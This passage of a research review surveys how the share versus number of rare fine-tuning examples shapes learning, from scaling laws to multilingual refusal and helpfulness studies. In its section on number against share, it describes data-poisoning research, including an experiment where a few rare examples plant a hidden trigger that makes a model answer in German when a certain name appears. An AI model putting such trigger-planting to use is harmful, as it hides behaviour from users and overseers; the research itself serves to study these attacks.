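One consequence of the law depends less on exact values. If two groups differ only in how many users belong to them, the mix with the lowest average error over all users gives the smaller group more than its natural share, because error falls fastest for the group with the fewest examples. With p = 0.5, a group with 1% of the users should supply about 4.5% of the training data.

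The same steepness can look like a threshold. With the total fixed at 10,000 photographs, the average error over all users rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% of the set. For skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. A sharp rise doesn't prove that there is a minimum below which nothing is learned, because a smooth power law is also steep at small counts. The fits can't show whether such a minimum exists, because they cover only groups above a certain size (500 for the photographs).

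Rolf and colleagues also tried to make up for a small share by giving the rare group more weight in training. This helped most when the group's share was very small, but it helped less than a better mix of data, and it increased the error on the book reviews. Weighting also brought only a small gain in the worked example from Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

### Groups that the model already represents alike

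Fitting the law requires training many models, so it would help a developer to know in advance whether a group needs its own data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose predicting this from the pretrained model. According to their latent separation hypothesis, a group's share of the data matters to the extent that the model represents the group's examples differently from other examples with the same label.

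To measure separation, they passed test examples through the model and recorded the activations in the last layer before the output. For each activation, they calculated the total variation distance between its distributions in the two groups, comparing only examples with the same label, and then averaged these distances. The average is 0 if the two distributions are identical for every activation and 1 if they do not overlap for any. For refusal, the corresponding measurement would compare harmful English requests with harmful Swahili requests, and harmless English requests with harmless Swahili requests.

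Their simplest experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green, which a small network had to classify as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the network represented red and green digits almost alike. When fine-tuning left out one colour, accuracy on that colour hardly changed. The network represented low and high digits about twice as far apart as red and green ones, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share of the fine-tuning data shrank. The groups had equal shares in pretraining and equal starting accuracy, so neither could explain the difference.

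Alloula and colleagues then fine-tuned models on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments, using BERT, an early language model, for the comments. They divided the data in 19 ways, for example by the patient's sex or by whether a comment mentions religion. For each division, they built fine-tuning sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the fitted gain in accuracy between a 0% and a 100% share was 12.9 points for skin photographs divided by source, 9.4 points for comments divided by whether they mention sexual orientation, and 0.4 points for X-rays divided by sex.

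Separation predicted these differences much better in some cases than in others. When they fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch, the correlation between separation and sensitivity to share ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across datasets. For two large radiology models that other researchers had trained on over a million images, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about a tenth of the variation between groups, and one of 0.95 for about nine tenths.

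They also tested three rival explanations for sensitivity: a group's share of the pretraining data, the pretrained model's accuracy on the group, and the imbalance between the two labels within it. None explained sensitivity consistently across the datasets. But on the comments, the only text in the study, the pretrained model's accuracy and label imbalance each correlated with sensitivity at above 0.9 in absolute value, so the text results don't single out separation as the cause.

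A theorem that covers any classifier reading a fixed representation supports one direction of the hypothesis. If the total variation distance between the groups is at most ε within each label, then changing the mix of groups can change accuracy on a group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. At ε = 0.05, the 2ε term is 10 percentage points. Evidence that separation causes sensitivity is weaker. Alloula and colleagues trained an X-ray model with a penalty that pulled the groups together, which reduced separation by 13% and removed the sensitivity to share. However, that sensitivity had been only about one percentage point, and the penalty lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 73.7%.

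Alloula and colleagues tested no shares between 0% and 10%, the range where a developer with very rare data most needs an answer. For the comments, 10% meant 2,400 examples out of 24,000. Near 0% and near 100%, the loss changed about twice as fast as over the whole range, so the first examples probably matter more than later ones, but the study doesn't show whether 40 would be enough. The total was also fixed within each comparison, so number and share rose together. Alloula and colleagues also fitted Rolf and colleagues' law with a varying total, but the fits were unstable because some groups did not improve with more data of their own. They leave mixtures of languages in large language models to future work.

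### A threshold for facts

In these studies error changes gradually with the amount of data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a case where almost nothing happens until the share passes a critical value. They invented biographies with five facts each, such as birthplace and employer, mixed them into text from the web, and trained language models on the mixture from scratch. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mixture with 320,000 biographies, recalled the following percentages of the facts:

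| Share of biographies in the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing gets 0.4% right, so at a share of 20% the model had learned nothing. Gu and colleagues extended the run at 20% until the model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times, and recall was still near zero. At a share of 80% the same model recalled 87% of the facts, so it had the capacity to store them. In a model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, recall stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%.

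Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to competition for the model's limited capacity. Storing a fact lowers the model's average error in proportion to how often the fact appears. Using the same capacity to predict web text better also lowers the error, but by less as the model improves. While each biography is rare, using the capacity for web text always lowers the error more, so a model that minimises its average error stores no biographies. Once the biographies are common enough that storing them lowers the error more, the model stores most of them.

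This account predicts that how often a fact must appear to be learned falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.28. The measured exponent was 1.15, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. The account also predicts that facts are easier to learn when fewer of them make up the same share of the text, because each one appears more often. With biographies at 20% of the text, the 410-million-parameter model learned practically nothing from the full set of 1.28 million. When Gu and colleagues cut the set to 800,000, the model recalled 1.2% of the facts about the remaining people, and at 720,000 it recalled 40%.

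Teaching a model to refuse in Swahili differs from teaching it people's birthplaces. One person's birthplace gives no clue to another's, so the model must store each fact separately, and more variety makes the task harder. Refusals share a common pattern, and after English fine-tuning the model can already refuse. The Swahili examples only have to extend refusal to new inputs, which should take little capacity, so the argument about competition gives no reason to expect that Swahili must make up 30% of the data.

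A model can need very little data to retain what it has already learned. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned language models on text from a single domain, which normally makes them forget some of their general knowledge. Adding as little as 1% pretraining data to the fine-tuning mix prevented this.

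Thresholds also appear when models learn rules rather than facts. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when models had to learn to calculate the slope of a line or pick the largest of 30 numbers, tasks with far too many possible inputs to memorise. The 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy at picking the largest number after fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than 0.01% of its training text. A rule that covers many inputs therefore seems to need a far smaller share of the training data than a list of facts. These models had to learn the rule from scratch, so they are more like a model that can't yet read the target language than one that reads it well.

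### Number against share

An experimenter can separate the effect of number from that of share by keeping one group's examples fixed and changing how many others surround them. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, using SFT on mathematics, programming and general chat data with LLaMA models of 7 to 33 billion parameters. With chat data alone, general helpfulness appeared between about 400 and 1,500 conversations and then improved slowly. Mathematical ability kept improving as the amount of data grew.

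They then fixed the chat data at about 1,500 conversations and raised the mathematics and programming data from 1/256 of the available examples to all of them. Scores on a test of general chat did not change significantly, although the share of chat data fell steeply. Mathematics scores likewise depended on the number of mathematics examples and hardly on the amount of chat data. Programming scores, however, changed with the ratio. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the chat data, which already contained some code in a different style.

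This is fairly direct evidence that number matters more than share for helpfulness. However, mathematics and programming examples also pair a request with a good answer, so they may teach some general helpfulness themselves. Similarly, English refusals may help teach the model to refuse in Swahili, but English examples in which the model answers everything may not.

Mixing the three kinds of data generally gave better results than training on one alone when the datasets were small, but it did worse with the full datasets. Rolf and colleagues' law can't produce this pattern. When Dong and colleagues trained on the abilities one after another instead of mixing them, the models lost earlier ones.

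Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, likewise found that the effect of rare fine-tuning examples depended on their number rather than their share of the data.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report results in which neither the number nor the share of rare examples is enough on its own. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ordinary examples mixed with a few that could teach it to answer in German when a request contains a certain name. Among 100,000 ordinary examples, 400 rare ones had no effect in any of three runs. At the best point in training, the model answered an average of 21% of the relevant requests in German with 500 rare examples and 78% with 1,500.

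The boundary between 400 and 500 rare examples is uncertain, because two further sets of runs with 500 rare and 100,000 ordinary examples gave best rates of 30%, 0% and 0% in one set and 0% and 6% in the other. The rare examples also signalled the habit only indirectly, so more of them may have been needed than if they had openly displayed the desired behaviour, as refusals do.

When the number of rare examples was fixed at 500, their share of the data mattered. The best rates were 10% and 24% with 25,000 ordinary examples, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. A larger number of rare examples can make up for a smaller share, however. With 1,500 rare examples among 400,000 ordinary ones, rates were still at least 42%, even though the share was 0.37%, below the 0.50% at which 500 examples mostly failed.

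### How batch size could reconcile the two accounts

Clarke and colleagues then kept the number and share of rare examples constant and changed only the batch size. With 500 rare examples among 100,000 ordinary ones, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced no German answers in any of nine runs. With batches of 256, the best rates of German answers were 24%, 2% and 24%. German answers therefore began to appear close to the batch size, about 201, at which a batch contains one rare example on average.

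Training adjusts the model once per batch. If rare examples have share s and a batch holds B examples, the batch contains B · s rare examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − s)^B. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression to describe how small batches lead to long absences and occasional spikes. In Clarke and colleagues' case, 92% of batches of 16 contain no rare example, compared with 53% of batches of 128 and 28% of batches of 256. Between one batch with a rare example and the next, there are on average 12 batches without one when the batch size is 16, and 0.4 when it is 256.

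Suppose that each training update on ordinary examples erases a little of the habit. If nearly every batch contains a rare example, the habit has little time to fade, and the outcome depends on how many rare examples appear in training overall. If most batches contain none, the gaps between rare examples lengthen as their share falls, and the habit may fade faster than it builds up. Experimenters working in these two ranges would therefore disagree about whether the number or the share of rare examples determines the outcome, though both could be right about their own experiments.

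About 200 ordinary examples separate two rare ones whatever the batch size, so this explanation also has to assume that many adjustments on small batches erase more than a few on large ones. That is plausible if each adjustment is about equally large, since batches of 16 bring 16 times as many adjustments as batches of 256. But then the size of the adjustments, which developers set through the learning rate, matters as much as the batch size.

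*Background Splitting* (2020), an image study of rare categories among a mass of irrelevant pictures, fits this reading. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best there with batches of 512 instead of the usual 64 or 128. The study's other experiments used batches of 1,024, and it notes that smaller batches can do slightly better but need lower learning rates and much longer training.

Rare examples can be enough even when they average fewer than one per batch. Clarke and colleagues' 1,500 examples among 400,000 averaged only 0.48 per batch. Dong and colleagues used batches of 16, so their 1,500 conversations averaged less than one per batch once the whole set exceeded 24,000 examples. Their largest mixtures were bigger than that, and chat scores did not fall. Batch size also does not explain the threshold for facts. When Gu and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024, recall stayed broadly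 the same at each share, though small batches did slightly better at the higher shares. Recall depended on how often a biography came up in the text rather than how often it came up per model update.

In the invented case with 40 Swahili examples in a set of 400,000 and batches of 64, the developer could get about one Swahili example per batch by repeating each of them about 160 times. Repetition worked well for the narrow habit in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Ten passes over 5,000 rare and 100,000 ordinary examples led to German answers in 72% of cases in one set of runs and 77% in another, and a single pass over ten times as many different examples led to 84%. But 5,000 examples cover one habit far more fully than 40 refusals cover the range of harmful requests, and repeating the 40 would not show the model any new kind of harmful request.

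## Helpfulness across languages: fine-tuning experiments

The developer in the invented case has 40 Swahili examples. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, tested 40 examples spread over eleven languages. Their result is the best-known evidence that very little target-language data can be enough for helpfulness, but it is dated because they used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Some experiments have supported the result, while others found that more data kept helping. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and in how well their pretrained base models already handled each language.

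### Forty examples in eleven languages

Shaham and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a small version of PaLM 2 whose pretraining text covered hundreds of languages. Their English set had 4,640 requests with answers. They took 1,000 from LIMA, a hand-picked collection, and 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a collection written by crowdworkers. They used Google Translate to translate the examples into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. This let them change the mix of languages in the fine-tuning data without changing its content.

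A model's Swahili score comes from comparing its answers to 617 test requests with those of a PaLM 2-S model fine-tuned on all 4,640 examples in Swahili. A larger PaLM 2 model judged each pair of answers twice, in both orders. An answer earned 1 point if the judge preferred it both times, 0.5 if the verdicts differed and 0 if it lost both times. The score is the average as a percentage, so 50 means parity with a model tuned only on the test language. The score is relative, so a model can also get 50 when both it and the comparison model write poor Swahili.

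Fine-tuning on just one language helped in the others. The model tuned on English had the highest average score. The model tuned on Hindi had the lowest, but it still scored above 30 in nine of the eleven other languages.

Shaham and colleagues then replaced 40 of the English examples, about 1% of the set, with examples in the eleven other languages, three or four per language. This brought most of the improvement that far larger replacements did. They also divided the whole set evenly among the twelve languages, with about 390 examples in each. The model trained on this mix matched or outperformed the single-language models in eight languages, though English scores fell as the number of English examples decreased.

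In another series of mixtures, replacing 1% of the English examples with examples in Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili (about eight per language) also raised the average score in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, which weren't in the fine-tuning data. So at least part of what the model learned from these examples wasn't specific to their languages.

Tuning on more languages helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Shaham and colleagues split a fixed number of examples evenly among one to six languages, adding the languages in three different orders. The average score in six other languages, not used for tuning, rose with each added language until it was almost 50 at four languages, and then levelled off. The researchers also divided the twelve languages into pairs and tuned a model on each pair. These bilingual models did better in the remaining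 ten languages than models tuned on either language alone.

The 40 examples had more influence in training than their number suggests. Training ran for 2,000 steps with 128 examples per batch, so a full run repeated each example about 55 times, though Shaham and colleagues selected the best checkpoint, which may have come earlier. Each batch contained 1.1 non-English examples on average, close to the level at which the German habit began to appear in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Shaham and colleagues did not test the same 40 examples among many more English ones, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the examples' number from the effect of their share of the data.

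The judge was reasonably reliable in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew, the only languages in which it was checked against human raters. Its agreement with them ranged from 75% in Hebrew to 79.5% in English, while the raters agreed with each other 79% to 85% of the time. No human raters checked its Swahili scores.

### Two or three languages for models trained mostly on English

PaLM 2 was unusually multilingual for its time. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, from the same period, studies models that saw much less text in other languages, mainly Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's pretraining text, and German, the next most common language, made up only 0.17%.

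The researchers began with 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant. They replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and finally French, raising the non-English share from zero to 31.25% in steps of 6.25 points. GPT-3.5 graded the helpfulness of answers to 300 translated test requests on a scale of 1 to 6. The researchers changed the grade to 1 if the answer was in the wrong language.

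The 200 Spanish examples alone greatly improved scores in languages with a high or medium amount of pretraining text. Scores levelled off once the mixture contained three languages, including English. They were about the same for languages inside and outside the mixture, and English scores hardly changed. Scores stayed low with every mixture in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which were too rare in Llama 2's pretraining text to be listed in Meta's published breakdown. Answers in these three languages passed an automatic language check, but most were nonsense.

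Each added language also brought 200 more non-English examples, so the main experiment does not separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples. In a follow-up that does, the researchers fixed the non-English examples at 400, or 12.5% of the set, and helpfulness rose steadily as they divided these among more languages. When they instead kept the languages fixed and added more examples, scores were mostly lower and improved less. For a developer who can afford 400 translations, this favours 80 in each of five languages over 400 in one, at least if the aim is helpfulness across many languages.

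Native conversations can differ from English ones in content as well as language, and the added variety of topics could have caused the improvement. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with translations of the original English conversations and found no significant difference.

The benefit depended on the task. Sentence simplification, where the answer should be in the same language as the input, showed the same pattern as chat. Gains were slight when the model had to copy an answer from a passage, and there were none on multiple-choice questions about common sense or on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

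### The right language and a good answer

A model can fail a French-speaking user by replying in English, or by replying in French with wrong or empty advice. A single helpfulness grade combines these two failures, especially when every answer in the wrong language gets the lowest grade. Much of Llama 2's improvement after 200 Spanish examples could have come from choosing the right language rather than giving better advice. The researchers suggest that a few multilingual examples teach the model the simple rule of answering in the language of the request.

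*Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) separated answer quality from language choice by scoring answers before and after a check that gave zero to any answer in the wrong language. Models tuned only on English lost far more points to the check than models tuned on several languages, because they often gave reasonable answers in a language the user had not used.

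Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, had people rate several qualities separately, each from 0 to 2. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and tested it on requests in French, Portuguese and Russian. These are the average ratings over the three languages:

| Fine-tuning data | Correct language | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy |
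|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 English examples | 1.27 | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| 15,000 English examples | 1.87 | 1.35 | 1.46 |
| 15,000 English examples plus their translations into the three languages | 1.96 | 1.09 | 1.24 |

When fine-tuned only on 15,000 English examples, the model nearly always answered in the right language, but its answers in other languages were less helpful and less accurate than its English answers, which scored 1.77 for helpfulness. Adding translations improved the choice of language, but the helpfulness and accuracy ratings fell. The size of the drop is uncertain because raters judged only 30 requests per language. GPT-3.5, which rated answers to 113 requests per language, also gave the model trained with translations a lower helpfulness score, 1.57 against 1.72.

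The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was crucial. When Chirkova and Nikoulina fine-tuned all of a model's parameters, a rate of 0.00001 worked well. At ten times that rate, models overfitted to the training language and sometimes used it to answer requests in other languages. At a tenth of 0.00001, they learned too little, and their answers were less relevant in some languages.

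*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* concluded that at least two fine-tuning languages were necessary. This isn't true in general, since Chirkova and Nikoulina's models answered in the right language after fine-tuning on English alone, when there was plenty of data and the learning rate was suitable. The earlier experiments used only 3,200 examples and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Either difference could explain why English alone did worse there. Fine-tuning on several languages doesn't guarantee answers in the right one either, as InstructGPT often answered in English when prompted in another language, although its data contained at least 20 languages.

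PaLM 2 rarely answered in the wrong language, even before it was tuned on the 40 examples. Shaham and colleagues read 240 answers from models tuned on a single language other than that of the request, and 239 were in the right language. The 40 examples must therefore have improved the answers in some other way, or at least made the judge more likely to prefer them. The judge only picked the better answer, so we can't tell from its choices whether the difference was in accuracy, detail or style.

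### Experiments in which more data helped

Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, used many more languages. They fine-tuned 52 versions of BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, each on one more language than the last. English came first, Chinese second, and the others in alphabetical order. The data came from a collection with about 65,000 translated examples in each of 52 languages. They tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense.

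On two of the tests, average accuracy tended to rise with the number of languages, well past the four at which Shaham and colleagues saw no further gain. On the third test it fluctuated. Results also differed greatly between languages. On one test, accuracy in Russian rose fairly consistently with the number of languages (a correlation of 0.81), whereas accuracy in Telugu tended to fall (−0.47). Chinese accuracy on two tests was worse after fine-tuning than before. On all three tests, accuracy dropped sharply when Korean was added, although training had gone normally, so individual points on these curves are not very reliable.

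Accuracy in a language usually rose as soon as that language was added to the fine-tuning data. Languages missing from the data gained much less when other languages were added. Haitian Creole and Basque, for example, were in BLOOM's pretraining text but not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning improved accuracy in both, but using dozens of languages instead of a few made little difference. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, by contrast, the first languages added to the mixture also helped languages outside it.

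*Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (Weber, Thellmann and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning in one language with fine-tuning in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish together. It tested a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on European languages, with English making up about 42% of the text, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on a scale from 1 to 10, using 80 two-part requests per language. The biggest gain from using all five languages was 0.99 points.

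That figure compares a model tuned on about 64,000 examples in each of five languages with one tuned on 64,000 examples in Italian, not English. The five-language model therefore had five times as much data. Weber and colleagues also built mixtures the same size as a single-language set, with only 206 examples per language. These small mixtures mostly helped Mixtral. They helped the 7-billion-parameter model in some cases and hurt it in others, depending on where the examples came from and whether English was included. The smaller model also did better with tens of thousands of examples than with about 1,000.

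GPT-4's grades are weak evidence of small differences between models. In a German comparison, human raters agreed with each other on 56% of first answers and with GPT-4 on 39%. But the raters preferred the five-language model to the German-only one in 62.8% of their judgments, which supports the direction of the result. Weber and colleagues graded each model only once per language, so they could not measure how much a score would vary between runs.

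Chen and colleagues translated about 52,000 English examples into eight languages. They compared fine-tuning on all nine versions, about 468,000 examples, with fine-tuning on a random sample of them no larger than the English original. Training on the full set gave slightly better results in the six training languages they tested, but worse results in Bengali and Norwegian, which neither set included. They conclude that too much training on a fixed group of languages can reduce transfer to others. However, they tested only 50 requests per language and two languages outside the training data, and the Norwegian scores were so low that they suspected an outlier.

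In languages distant from English, models tuned only on English did much worse than models tuned on the nine-language sample. The English-only models kept reasonable scores in Spanish and French but scored very low in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, except for BLOOM in Chinese when all of its parameters were trained. With the same number of examples and the same training compute, it was better to spread the examples over nine languages.

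### Why some experiments found a plateau and others did not

| Study | Base model | Non-English examples | Measure | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaham and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | 40 to about 4,250, replacing English | Preference over a model tuned on the test language | Most of the gain from 40 examples, plateau at about four languages |
| *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* | Llama 2 7B | 200 to 1,000, replacing English | Grade from 1 to 6, with 1 for the wrong language | Plateau at two or three languages |
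| Chen and colleagues | BLOOM, LLaMA and others | About 46,000 or 416,000 | Grade from 1 to 3, with 0 for the wrong language | Slight gain in training languages, loss in others |
| Weber and colleagues | A European 7B model and Mixtral | About 800 to 256,000 | Grade from 1 to 10 | Gains from large sets, mixed results from small ones at 7B |
| Ji and Chen | BLOOM 7.1B | Up to 3.3 million, added to English | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Average gains well beyond four languages, uneven across languages |

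Differences in the amount of data explain part of the disagreement. Ji and Chen added a full translated set with each language, so the amount of training data grew 52-fold as the number of languages grew. Weber and colleagues' largest gains came from sets five times as large as the comparison sets. Translations repeat the same content, but they still give the model more training in each language. Shaham and colleagues held the total amount of data fixed, as did Chen and colleagues with their sample, and both found that a small amount per language achieved most of what a large amount did.

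The tasks also differ. In open-ended chat, a model may already be able to answer in Finnish and need only a few examples to start doing so. A multiple-choice question can't be answered in the wrong language or format, so a few examples have little to correct. Any improvement there has to come from understanding the language better, which plausibly takes thousands of examples. This would explain why the Llama 2 experiments found no gain on multiple-choice questions from 200 examples per language, whereas Ji and Chen found some from 65,000.

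Scores can also plateau because of how helpfulness is measured. When a model switches from answering in English to answering in Finnish, GPT-3.5's grade, on a scale of 1 to 6, can rise from the lowest to one of the highest. These grades are less suited to detecting that a Finnish answer has become slightly more accurate. The scores for PaLM 2 are limited by their point of comparison, a model tuned on 4,640 examples in the test language. A score of 50 means that a model has caught up with that one, but a model tuned on 60,000 examples might be better than both.

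The choice of base model matters most when there is the least fine-tuning data. Mixtral did well with 206 examples per language, while the European model with 7 billion parameters gave erratic results. In the Llama 2 experiments, most languages reached their plateau with three fine-tuning languages at 7 billion parameters but needed only two at 70 billion, where many also scored about as well as English. A larger model seems to need less fine-tuning to use what it learned in pretraining.

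### Does pretraining exposure limit transfer?

The two small-dose studies appear to disagree about how much transfer to a language depends on pretraining exposure to it. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* identifies pretraining exposure as the limiting factor, but Shaham and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.22) between a language's share of PaLM 2's pretraining text and transfer.

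Shaham and colleagues tested whether the amount of a source language, such as Russian, in PaLM 2's pretraining data predicts how well a model tuned on that language does in other languages. The Llama 2 experiments concern the target language, testing whether a model tuned on English and Spanish does worse in Icelandic because Llama 2's pretraining data contained little Icelandic. The amount of pretraining data could be a good predictor of transfer for source languages but not for target languages, or the reverse.

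The correlation would also be weak evidence by itself, because it covers only eleven languages (Shaham and colleagues left out English). A standard 95% confidence interval around 0.22 runs from about −0.44 to 0.72, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

Even for target languages, their scoring method would hide most of the effect. Suppose PaLM 2 knew a language so badly that every version of the model deserved a 2 out of 6. Comparing the mixed-language model with the single-language model would then give a score of 50, the same as if both were excellent. Grades on a fixed scale would show that both were bad. Shaham and colleagues also chose all their languages from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining text, so none was comparable to Icelandic in Llama 2. They acknowledge that a model's general performance in a language tends to rise with its share of the pretraining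 text.

Comparisons between base models support the idea that the amount of target-language text in a model's pretraining data limits transfer. With the same fine-tuning data, Llama 3 8B was much better than Llama 2 7B in Greek and Hindi, and even better than Llama 2 70B, but it was still poor in Icelandic. Llama 3 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. Greater exposure to Greek and Hindi is the likely cause of the improvement, but this is unproven because Meta did not disclose how much of either language was in Llama 3's pretraining data, and the model also has a larger vocabulary. Falcon 7B, whose pretraining data seems to have contained an even higher share of English than Llama 2's, gave useful answers only in Chinese and the major European languages.

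Ji and Chen found the same pattern in the extreme case of Quechua, which was absent from both BLOOM's pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. The model's accuracy in Quechua stayed close to that of the untuned model however many other languages they added. But a large amount of fine-tuning data in a language could partly make up for a lack of pretraining in it, though forty examples would be very unlikely to. Estonian, Italian and Thai were not among BLOOM's intended pretraining languages, and accuracy in each rose once 65,000 examples in that language were added. (The pretraining data may have accidentally included some text in these languages.)

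The exposure to a language that a model needs can be a tiny share of its pretraining text and still amount to many tokens. Slovenian made up 0.01% of Llama 2's pretraining text, or about 200 million tokens. In the Llama 2 experiments, it counts as a medium-resource language, the group in which a few hundred examples in other languages brought large gains. A developer who wants to predict transfer should therefore check how many tokens of the target language the model was trained on, since a percentage alone can mislead.

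Similarity between languages predicts transfer less dependably. Shaham and colleagues tuned models on seven Slavic languages and found that neither a shared script nor mutual intelligibility clearly improved transfer. Croatian and Czech, which use the Latin alphabet, transferred to Russian better than Serbian, which shares the Cyrillic alphabet with Russian. In Ji and Chen's experiments, however, family relationship to the fine-tuning languages often predicted accuracy better than the number of languages did. For Swahili on one test, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for family relationship and 0.56 for the number of languages. But their measure of relationship adds up the similarity of every language in the mixture to the test language, including the test language itself, so part of the high figure for Swahili may only reflect the benefit of adding Swahili.

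### Newer models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that a moderate amount of fine-tuning data is enough for chat in well-supported languages, and that stronger multilingual models need less. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Cohere's multilingual model Aya 23 on mixtures of 10,000 English examples and between 0 and 5,000 examples in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to general requests and penalized answers in the wrong language.

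For the Aya model with about 7 billion parameters, helpfulness stopped improving at about 400 examples per language. At that point, the 1,600 non-English examples made up 14% of the data, and the gap to English had narrowed by 6.8 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 12.3 points, and Shimabucoro and colleagues attribute the larger gain to its having less multilingual text in its pretraining data. The Aya model with 35 billion parameters was almost as helpful after English-only fine-tuning as with any amount of added non-English data.

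The smaller Aya model needed about 13 times as many examples per language to reach its best score in mathematics as in chat. This supports the explanation that a small amount of fine-tuning data brings out existing abilities, while solving problems in another language takes more training. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the difference largely disappeared, and performance on both tasks levelled off after 200 to 400 examples per language.

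Scores in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which were not in the fine-tuning data, rose and fell with scores in the four languages that were, but stayed about as far behind as after English-only training. For the larger model, the gap in chat was minimal from the start. When Shimabucoro and colleagues trained that model on chat, summaries and mathematics together, it scored slightly higher in chat and mathematics in the languages left out than in those included.

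The smallest amount of data tested in these experiments was 100 examples per language, about 30 times what Shaham and colleagues used. The curves therefore don't show the effect of three or four examples per language, and nobody appears to have repeated that test on a recent model. This gap hardly matters for Aya 35B's chat performance in these languages, since there was little left to gain from any amount of data.

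Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, provide a comparison across more recent model families. They fine-tuned nine models on about 503,000 examples in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and fine-tuned the same models on the original English sources. About 69% of the multilingual set is not in English, so this is a very large dose. It raised the average over eight multilingual benchmarks for seven of the nine models. On a benchmark that checks whether answers in the five languages obey specific instructions, the gains over English-only data were as follows:

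| Model family | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 32B) | +11.8 | +13.8 | +9.5 |
| EuroLLM (1.7B, 9B, 22B) | +4.6 | +8.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 8B, 14B) | +3.1 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

OLMo 2, whose pretraining text was mostly English, gained several times as much as Qwen3, which has broader language coverage. If half a million examples improve Qwen3 by only one to three points, a small number can't be expected to help it much, and English-only fine-tuning already comes close to the multilingual result. Pretraining coverage doesn't fully explain the difference between models, since EuroLLM was built for European languages and still gained more than Qwen3. The multilingual set also differs from the English sources in more than language, because Baiamonte and colleagues used open models to rewrite many of its answers.

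All five languages in *Multi-SFT* are well-resourced. For rarer ones, the best recent evidence is in *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026), which reports 220 fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The training mixtures contained one to ten languages, with the same translated examples in each language. The experiments tested how well models solved school mathematics problems, with roughly 10,000 training examples per language, and how well they issued correctly formatted commands to other software, with roughly 3,000.

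Adding one language to the English fine-tuning data raised median accuracy in that language by 8.4 points for mathematics and 9.3 points for software commands. Accuracy in other non-English languages rose by 1.6 and 3.4 points, and English improved slightly too. As more languages were added, accuracy levelled off in well-resourced languages but kept rising in low-resource ones. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, accuracy on software commands instead declined slightly after four or five languages.

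Dhaliwal and colleagues then tested whether examples from a variety of other languages can replace examples in the target language. They compared a model tuned on English and the target language with models tuned on four, six or nine languages that did not include the target. For Spanish and Japanese, the models tuned on six or nine other languages always did at least as well, within the statistical uncertainty. For the low-resource languages, even the models tuned on nine other languages matched those tuned on the target language in only 62.5% of cases and never beat them.

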